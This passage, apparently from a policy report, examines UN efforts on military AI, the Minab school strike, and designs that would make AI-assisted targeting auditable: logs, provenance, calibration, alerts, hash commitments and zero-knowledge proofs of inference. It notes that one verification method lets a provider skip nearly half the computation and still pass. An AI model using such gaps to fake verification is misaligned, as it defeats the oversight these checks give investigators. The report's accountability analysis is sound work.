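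The Security Council gave more attention to targeting on 24 November 2026, in an open debate under Latvia's presidency on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Guterres said that algorithms were reportedly shaping which targets are selected, and that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". He repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). India called for human oversight when armed forces use AI in conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026).

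None of these meetings is known to have led to a resolution on military AI. The Council did agree unanimously on a statement in September 2026 about terrorists who use AI, drones and satellites, according to Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*. Members could agree more easily because the statement concerned terrorists' weapons rather than their own, but the talks over its language on technology were still reportedly tense, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) noted on the day.

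*Aware but Unwired* gives institutional reasons why the Council has done so little. The Council has no regular access to technical experts, rarely considers AI when it discusses particular countries, and struggles to attribute responsibility. An informal group of experts on technology, which first met on 18 November, might help with the lack of expertise, but better expertise would not remove the American veto. Attribution is less of an obstacle than the paper implies, at least for Minab, since the UN fact-finding mission attributed that strike without access to Maven.

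### Minab in the Council

The Council held an emergency meeting on the war in Iran on 28 February, the day missiles hit the school. Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, accused the United States and Israel of attacking civilians. In March the United States took over the Council's rotating presidency, and its first meeting was on children, technology and education in conflict, chaired by the First Lady, Melania Trump. Iravani told reporters that the meeting was hypocritical while American missiles were hitting Iranian schools.

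The Council has published no demand that the United States explain how the school became a target. In the November speech that Xinhua reported, Guterres warned against using AI as an alibi but did not name Minab or any other strike.

### Other UN routes

In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. The resolution affirms that international law applies to AI systems from design to decommissioning. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons, such as decision support.

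The United Nations report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025, A/80/78) notes several states' concern that complex AI systems are "black boxes". It lists "explainability, understandability and traceability" among the principles that states considered, but doesn't specify who should receive an explanation or what the explanation must contain. It also includes a suggestion that AI could make civilian casualties easier to investigate.

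Some states wanted a binding legal framework, while others saw no need for new law yet. Several rejected norms for responsible use because the idea lacked consensus, and some thought "meaningful human control" was too poorly defined. Guterres recommended a dedicated process on military AI that would include every state. The Assembly has since set up recurring discussions, but its resolutions can't oblige a government to disclose its files.

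The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are older but have also stalled. In November 2026 about 100 countries tried and failed to start negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) from the day of the November debate. The talks require consensus, so a few governments can block them. Even a treaty would probably not cover decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender.

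In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research announced a forum on military AI that brings together governments, companies and researchers. Its director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. All five permanent members of the Security Council have helped fund the centre that runs it. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI. Such guidelines could lead suppliers to keep better records, but a government would still decide who sees those records.

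Fact-finding missions have come closest to answering questions about particular strikes. The mission that examined Minab works for the UN Human Rights Council, a separate body of 47 states, none of which has a veto. Such missions can interview survivors and examine satellite images and missile fragments, but they can't compel a government to hand over anything. The Minab mission could identify the missiles, but without that power it had to infer how American staff had handled the target.

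### A permanent member: the United States

Suppose Iran asked the Council to order the United States to disclose the history of the Minab target entry, Maven's recommendation and the checks by staff. Iran could probably get a debate, but an order under Chapter VII of the Charter would fail because the United States could veto it. Iran's supporters could instead propose an investigation under article 34, which is outside Chapter VII, and insist that the United States abstain. They would need nine votes and a Council willing to revive the abstention rule, which it has neglected since 1960.

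Under a procedure adopted in 2022, the General Assembly meets after a veto to debate it and invites the member that cast it to speak. Other governments can then ask for reasons, but the member can explain its vote without explaining the strike.

So the Council can't force the United States to disclose anything about Minab. The United States could still choose to answer, as it did in 1988. Its own inquiry is reportedly finished, which means much of the answer must already exist. The United States could tell the Council how old the target entry was and whether anyone had verified it, without revealing how Maven ranks targets. For some other strikes, it may be unable to answer even if it wants to, because the military says it can't tell whether it used AI.

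### A state without a veto: Israel

Israel has no veto, so the Council could legally order it to disclose how Lavender works. The Council has made similarly strong demands before. In 2002 it demanded that Iraq give weapons inspectors unrestricted access to sites, records and people. In 2005, after the murder of the former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri, it required Syria to let investigators question its officials. Within weeks, five Syrian officials went to Vienna for interviews.

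Unlike Israel, which the United States usually protects with its veto, Syria and Iraq had no permanent member willing to veto those orders. Between October 2023 and September 2025, the United States vetoed six draft resolutions that called for a pause or ceasefire in Gaza. It would probably also veto an order to open an Israeli intelligence system, especially since such an order might set a precedent for Maven.

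A weaker request might pass, but Israel could refuse to comply. In April 2002 the Council unanimously welcomed a UN fact-finding team for the Jenin refugee camp in the West Bank, where Israeli forces had fought Palestinian militants. Israel agreed to receive the team, then objected to its membership and mandate. Secretary-General Kofi Annan disbanded the team before it arrived.

Even a state that obeys an order may not convince anyone. Iraq gave inspectors a declaration of almost 12,000 pages in December 2002. The United States considered it false and invaded three months later, but found no stockpiles of the weapons it had accused Iraq of having. Iraq's earlier deceptions had made its denials hard to believe, and the inspectors had not had time to settle the matter. Israel would have similar difficulty proving its statement that it doesn't use AI to predict who is a militant. Inspectors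 could find no such predictions in one database, but they would also have to establish that no other system made them.

How far outsiders can check an answer depends on the question:

| Question | Can outsiders check the answer without the state's records? |
|---|---|
| Whose missile hit the site? | Often, from fragments, videos and satellite images |
| Was the site civilian? | Often, from photographs, local records and witnesses |
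| How old was the intelligence, and who checked it? | No, unless someone leaks it |
| What did the software recommend, and what did the officer see? | No, unless someone leaks it |
| How often was the software wrong? | Only in part; they can investigate the sites that were hit, but not the ones it flagged and officers rejected |

For the last three questions, inspectors would need records that the state could not have altered after the strike and proof that the software they were testing was the version the officers had used.

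## Which records and designs would make an answer possible?

An army has to decide to keep such records before a strike, because nobody can later recover what a screen showed unless it was saved. Most of the useful measures are ordinary engineering. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for US national security agencies that there is often a gap between stating high-level goals for AI and putting them into practice. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, want armed forces to require explainability and auditability when they design a system, rather than trying to add them after buying it.

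### Logs and provenance

To make a decision possible to reconstruct, a log must cover the people as well as the software. It must record the input, the model version, the output and the cut-off in force, along with what was on the screen, which records the staff opened, how long they looked at them and what they approved. The tapes from the USS Vincennes are a good example, because investigators could check the crew's account against them.

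Storing the records is cheap. If each recommendation, with its image and messages, takes up 50 megabytes, a thousand a day come to about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Connecting old databases that use different formats costs much more. A log also creates evidence against the people who keep it, which may be the main reason not to keep one.

The public does not know how much the Maven Smart System logs. Palantir advertises audit logs and tools for tracing data in its commercial software, yet the US military says it can't tell whether specific strikes involved AI. If that is true, either the logs leave out AI's role or nobody can search them by strike. The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but exempts military ones.

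To show provenance, software has to store a link from every item to the items it came from. For example, a mark on the map links to a detection, which links to a dated image. The software can then follow these links and display the age of the oldest source beside the mark.

Each database entry needs separate dates for when someone observed the site, when someone typed in the entry and when someone last confirmed it. If a clerk copied a 2013 observation into a new database in 2024 and the screen showed only the entry date, the information would look eleven years newer than it was. Old records often lack these dates, so staff would have to mark them "age unknown" or check the sites again. If CNN's sources are right that the Pentagon's platform produced alerts about old intelligence, it must keep some dates.

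### Saved versions

To rerun a decision, investigators need the original software as well as the original input. Storing the software is a smaller obstacle than ownership. A language model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and many image classifiers take up less than one. But suppliers rarely hand over the weights of their best commercial models, so a contract would have to oblige them to keep every version the military had used and to run it for investigators. The ICRC's *Collaboration without over reliance* (2026) says that states, not industry, are ultimately responsible for respecting international humanitarian law, so an army can't excuse a missing version by blaming its supplier. Nobody has said publicly whether the Pentagon saved the version of Claude and the prompts that it used in the war with Iran.

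Even the same model may not produce the same text twice. As Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains, AI chips use rounded arithmetic whose results can change with the order of the additions and the number of requests the chip handles together. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, for example,

$$(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}=0,\qquad 1+(10^{16}-10^{16})=1$$

because a computer cannot store the extra 1 next to so large a number. For a classifier, such differences matter only when a score is very close to the cut-off. A language model bases each word on the earlier ones, so one changed word can alter the rest of a summary. The army should therefore save the original output too, and use the replay to test what caused it.

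Saved versions also help with legal reviews, which go out of date when a supplier replaces a model. Assaad and Dorsey point out that reviews can also go out of date when users give a system a new job. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. Together, saved versions and logs show what a review covered and how people later used the system.

### Error rates and confidence scores

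A commander needs to know how often the classifier is wrong about this kind of target in this kind of place. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only about 30% in snow. So the US military has measured at least some of these differences, but it doesn't routinely publish them.

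Measuring a classifier's error rate for every combination of target and terrain takes many pictures. If a classifier makes no errors in $n$ tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 tests without an error. For ten types of target in five kinds of terrain, that means 15,000 pictures, and someone has to know the right answer for each. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to collect data that cover every aspect of a battlefield. A screen could show "not tested here" for combinations that have not been tested.

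Error rates would also help settle a public dispute. Advocates say that Maven made targeting more accurate and reduced harm. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an investigation for The Intercept, that there is no evidence for this. But a rise in civilian deaths is weak evidence that the software made things worse, because commanders may have loosened their rules or attacked more towns in the same period. A record of how many flags were wrong would give both sides better evidence.

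Confidence scores are easier to improve. Neural networks are often overconfident, and in 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that a simple correction removes much of the problem. Engineers divide every raw score $z_k$ by the same number $T$, which they choose using labelled pictures that the network did not train on:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For a picture with raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, setting $T$ to 2 lowers the top confidence score from 0.84 to 0.63. The label stays the same, so the classifier makes as many errors as before. But officers get a better idea of how many errors to expect.

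Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration tends to get worse as pictures become less like the training data. If only the share of military objects changes, staff can correct for it with another formula:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ is the share in the test pictures, $b'$ is the share in the new district, and $p$ and $p'$ are the old and corrected scores. A score of 0.95 from a test set that was half military means odds of 19 to 1. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, the odds fall to 19 to 99, and the corrected score is about 0.16. The formula doesn't work if the vehicles or their surroundings also look different. No public source shows that a targeting system in use applies either correction.

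### Alerts that require a reason

The reported alerts about old intelligence did not save the school in Minab. If analysts had to enter a reason to close an alert, ignoring one would take longer and the record would show who did it.

Hospitals have long experience with alerts in prescribing software. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a very hard-to-override alert against prescribing two drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding when taken together. Clinicians gave up the prescription after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment four patients needed.

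Armies should probably reserve such alerts for a few serious faults, such as a target with only one source or no recent image. If 300 of 1,000 proposed targets trigger an alert and a proper reason takes two minutes to write, staff will spend ten more hours on the list. That matters in an urgent attack but much less for a list of buildings. The reason should stay in the target file so that the officer who approves the strike can read it. Staff might still write "checked" without checking, but investigators could then question them about a specific false statement.

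It is unclear whether the Pentagon's alerts required a reason. If staff could ignore them repeatedly, they were probably easy to dismiss.

### Models built to be readable

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should use models they can understand for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model.

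Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. Some American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Rudin and colleagues used a program to find a short set of rules for the same task. The rules predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses much more information and has a secret formula. The rules may still be unfair, but a defendant can see them and object.

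She also argues more generally that many models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is most plausible for tables of facts, where each column already means something. Systems that score people from their phone records and addresses use, or could use, this sort of data. In a readable points system, the WhatsApp group that raised a man's score from 71 to 84 would appear as "13 points". An officer could ask why it was worth that many, but the model would still be wrong if its training labels were wrong.

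Photographs are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin, Chaofan Chen and colleagues built a network called ProtoPNet that compares patches of a picture with patches from its training pictures and adds up the similarities to classify it. On a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. Several ProtoPNets combined were about as accurate as some of the best networks of the time.

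The loss of accuracy is small for birds, but it is less clear that people can understand ProtoPNet's explanations. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that ordinary image compression, which people barely notice, could change which patches ProtoPNet treated as similar. Sunnie Kim and colleagues then tested several kinds of explanation on people, including ProtoPNet's. The explanations made people trust wrong predictions as well as right ones, and did not help them tell the two apart.

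People can find it harder to spot a model's errors when the model is fully readable. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model's predictions of apartment prices. Participants who could see the whole formula were better at working out what it would predict but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Readable models are therefore likely to help investigators with weeks to study a decision more than officers with seconds to make one.

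A compromise is to let a neural network detect parts, such as an aerial or a row of lorries, and let a readable rule combine them into a score. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that networks of this kind were about as accurate as ordinary ones on birds and knee X-rays. An analyst who can see that the "aerial" is a washing line can cross it out and get a new score. The main drawback is that people have to label the parts in thousands of training pictures. There is no public evidence that Maven's recognition models work this way.

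### One record for several audiences

An officer, an investigator and a bereaved family need different explanations of the same strike. Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, propose drawing all these explanations from one record. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded their work.

The proposal starts from Richard Tomsett and colleagues' list of six groups that might want an explanation of a system: its creators, its operators, people who make decisions based on its output, people affected by those decisions, people whose personal data was used to train it, and people who examine it from outside. A man whom Lavender scored could belong to two of these groups if his phone records were also in the training data.

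Preece and Cerutti propose an "explanation object" with three layers, and would give each group a different part of it. The first layer, traceability, ties the explanation to the model's internal states, to show that the system "did the thing right". The second, justification, links features of the input to the result in terms people can follow, to show that the system "did the right thing". The third, assurance, refers to policies and rules, to give people confidence that the system generally "does the right thing".

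In their example, cameras in a marketplace detect what looks like violence. The system then retrieves sound recordings and finds rhythmic chanting, which together with the footage suggests a harmless local dance. The first layer would highlight the movements and sounds that mattered. The second would explain why the system inferred a dance, and the third would show that the analysis had considered both a harmless and an aggressive reading.

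Nobody has yet shown that this design works in the field. Its second and third layers are post-hoc, so an unfaithful explanation could enter the record there. In one version of the story, the machine does not recognise the dance, but a person who knows the region does. The record therefore also needs to include what people knew and did, because most of the answers about Minab would be there.

Still, using one record is a good idea, because accounts written separately for the commander, the court and the public can become inconsistent. If officials extract each account from the same record, the public's can be shorter than the commander's, but anyone who holds both will notice a contradiction.

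### Inspectors and fingerprints

Someone outside the army has to be able to check that the extracts are accurate. The simplest way is to let an inspector with a security clearance read the full record and rerun the saved model. States agreed to something comparable in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During a surprise inspection, a state may cover sensitive equipment and ask the inspectors to choose a random share of its buildings instead of entering them all. But no state has ever requested such an inspection, and no international inspector is known to have examined a targeting system.

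Random choice would work well for strike records. If 5% of 1,000 records have a serious fault and an inspector reads 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty record is about

$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.95$$

The inspector also has to know that nobody edited the files before the visit. A cryptographic commitment can show this. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can find a second file that has the same one. On the day of the strike, the army publishes

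$$c=H(r,s)$$

where $r$ is the record, $s$ is a random number and $H$ is the hash function. Without the random number, an enemy could guess likely records and see which one matched. If the army later discloses $r$ and $s$, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with $c$.

One fingerprint can cover a whole day's records. Software combines the fingerprints of 1,000 records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains after ten rounds. To prove that one record was in the set, the army discloses that record and ten intermediate fingerprints, without revealing anything about the other 999. It can combine the fingerprints of a record's fields the same way, and so disclose the age of an image without naming the satellite.

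Web browsers already use public logs of this type to check websites' certificates, and doing so takes negligible computing power. No army is known to publish such fingerprints for its strikes.

A false record can also have a valid fingerprint. An army could also commit to two different records of the same strike and later disclose the more convenient one. Numbering the strikes and allowing only one record for each would let an inspector discover the duplicate. If the army published a fingerprint of the model's weights before a war, the inspector could confirm that the saved version matched it.

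### Proofs about a secret model

An inspector has to be able to run the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, a government could show that a particular secret model produced an output without giving anyone access to the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider commits to a model, then proves that each response came from it.

Such proofs depend on random checks that a cheat cannot prepare for. Much of a neural network's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that $A$ times $B$ equals $C$. A checker can pick a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether $A(Br)=Cr$, which for large tables is much quicker than redoing the multiplication. For example, let

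$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $A(Br)$ is 16 and 34, but $Cr$ is 16 and 36, so the claim is false. The last number in $C$ should have been 12. If the checker picks $r$ from a large enough range, a wrong table almost never passes. Modern systems extend these random checks to the whole calculation and add masks so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

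The time needed to prove an image classifier's results is already manageable. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), an early system took 88.3 seconds to prove one result from VGG-16, an older image classifier, and a later one took 2.2 seconds. At the later system's speed, proofs for 1,000 flagged buildings would take about 37 minutes. Proving every frame of an hour of drone video at 30 frames a second would take 66 hours, so an army would have to limit the proofs to frames that led to a recommendation.

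Language models are much larger. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, works on a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the resources the prototype needs. Solberg's system, Sable, works on smaller models but handles longer texts. The table gives text lengths in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

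| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active for each token |
| Longest text in the tests | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Time to prove, on one processor | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, averaged over batches of 24 |
| Compared with just running the model | 41 to 50 times as long | 72 to 94 times the computing |
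| Size of a proof | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check it | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| What it proves | The whole reply | By default, only one token |
| Does it hide the weights? | No | Yes |

Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proofs for 1,000 intelligence summaries of that length would cost $64. An army could also commit to the model and the records in advance and produce a proof only when someone disputes a strike.

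Text length is a harder limit. Forty intelligence reports of 500 words each come to roughly 27,000 tokens, more than either system has handled in these tests. Memory is part of the reason. *zkComposer* (2026) explains that a prover needs more memory for larger calculations, which restricts the models and inputs it can handle.

Both systems also replace the usual rounded arithmetic with whole numbers, so the army would have to run the whole-number version of its model from the start. Sable's version of its main model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

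Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees or reveal more about the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the model's normal arithmetic alone and checks random parts of it. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. The method also doesn't promise to catch small changes to the output, such as "school" becoming "depot". *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all the intermediate numbers of a model with 7 billion parameters in 5.8 milliseconds, where an older system needed 388 seconds for a full proof. It then discloses a few of those numbers and some of the weights for checking, which a government with a secret model would not want.

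Special chips can instead sign a statement about the software they ran. Song objects that this only moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer and its secret keys.

None of these methods can prove that the input was true. Song explicitly excludes the truth of information from external tools. A proof could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a model labelled certain pixels a weapons depot, even if the pixels were six years old or came from another town. The proof wouldn't show whether an officer saw the label, or whether the army also used a system it had not declared. For Lavender, a proof could confirm that the committed model gave a man a score of 84, but it couldn't explain why.

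*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI in use. It placed zero-knowledge proofs among the methods expected to need roughly five to ten more years of research. FlashProve and Sable appeared two months later, so that rating may already be too pessimistic. Ansari also found none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. That finding still stands, because such a state controls the data and the computers and decides which systems to disclose.

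Inspectors will therefore still be needed. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) similarly concludes that a treaty to pause AI training would for now have to rely on means such as inspectors and satellites. In a case like Minab, an inspector with a sealed copy of the target entry could establish more than any proof about a model.

### A sample strike record

Here is how one record could serve three audiences, using the invented strike on the flour warehouse:

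| Field | Commander, before approving | Public, afterwards | Security Council, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Site | Warehouse, exact coordinates | Warehouse, nearest town | Exact coordinates |
| 2. Origin of the proposal | Classifier, version 3.2 | Software | Version, with the fingerprint of its weights |
| 3. Label and score | "Weapons depot", 0.91 | "Weapons depot" | Label; only the inspector sees the score |
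| 4. Source and age | One image, six years old, satellite named | A satellite image more than five years old | Year of the image; satellite withheld |
| 5. Second, recent source | None; the rules require one | None, although the rules required one | Same, with the text of the rule |
| 6. Error rate in this district | Not measured | 60 of 400 proposed sites checked since were civilian | Same, with the sampling method |
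| 7. Alerts | "Image too old"; an analyst dismissed it, writing "known depot" | An analyst dismissed a warning about the image's age | Same, with the analyst's reason; name withheld |
| 8. Expected civilian deaths | None, if the building is empty at night | None | Same, with the assumption |
| 9. Decision | The commander enters a name, the time and a reason | An officer approved the strike, believing the site held rockets | Rank, reason and how long the file was open |
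| 10. Result | Staff add it later | The warehouse held flour; six people died | Same, with the type of weapon |
| 11. Fingerprint of fields 1 to 9 | Software adds it on approval | The fingerprint, on the day of the strike | Same, with the data needed to check each disclosed field |

Fields 4 to 7 would have given the commander four reasons to wait, and none of them requires understanding how the network works. Engineers could attach a heat map to field 3 for an investigator.

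The army would have to store the image's age twice, once exactly and once as "more than five years", so that it could disclose the approximate age and keep the exact one sealed. An inspector or a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the two agree. A proof about one date is far easier than a proof about a neural network, and can be smaller than a kilobyte and take a fraction of a second.
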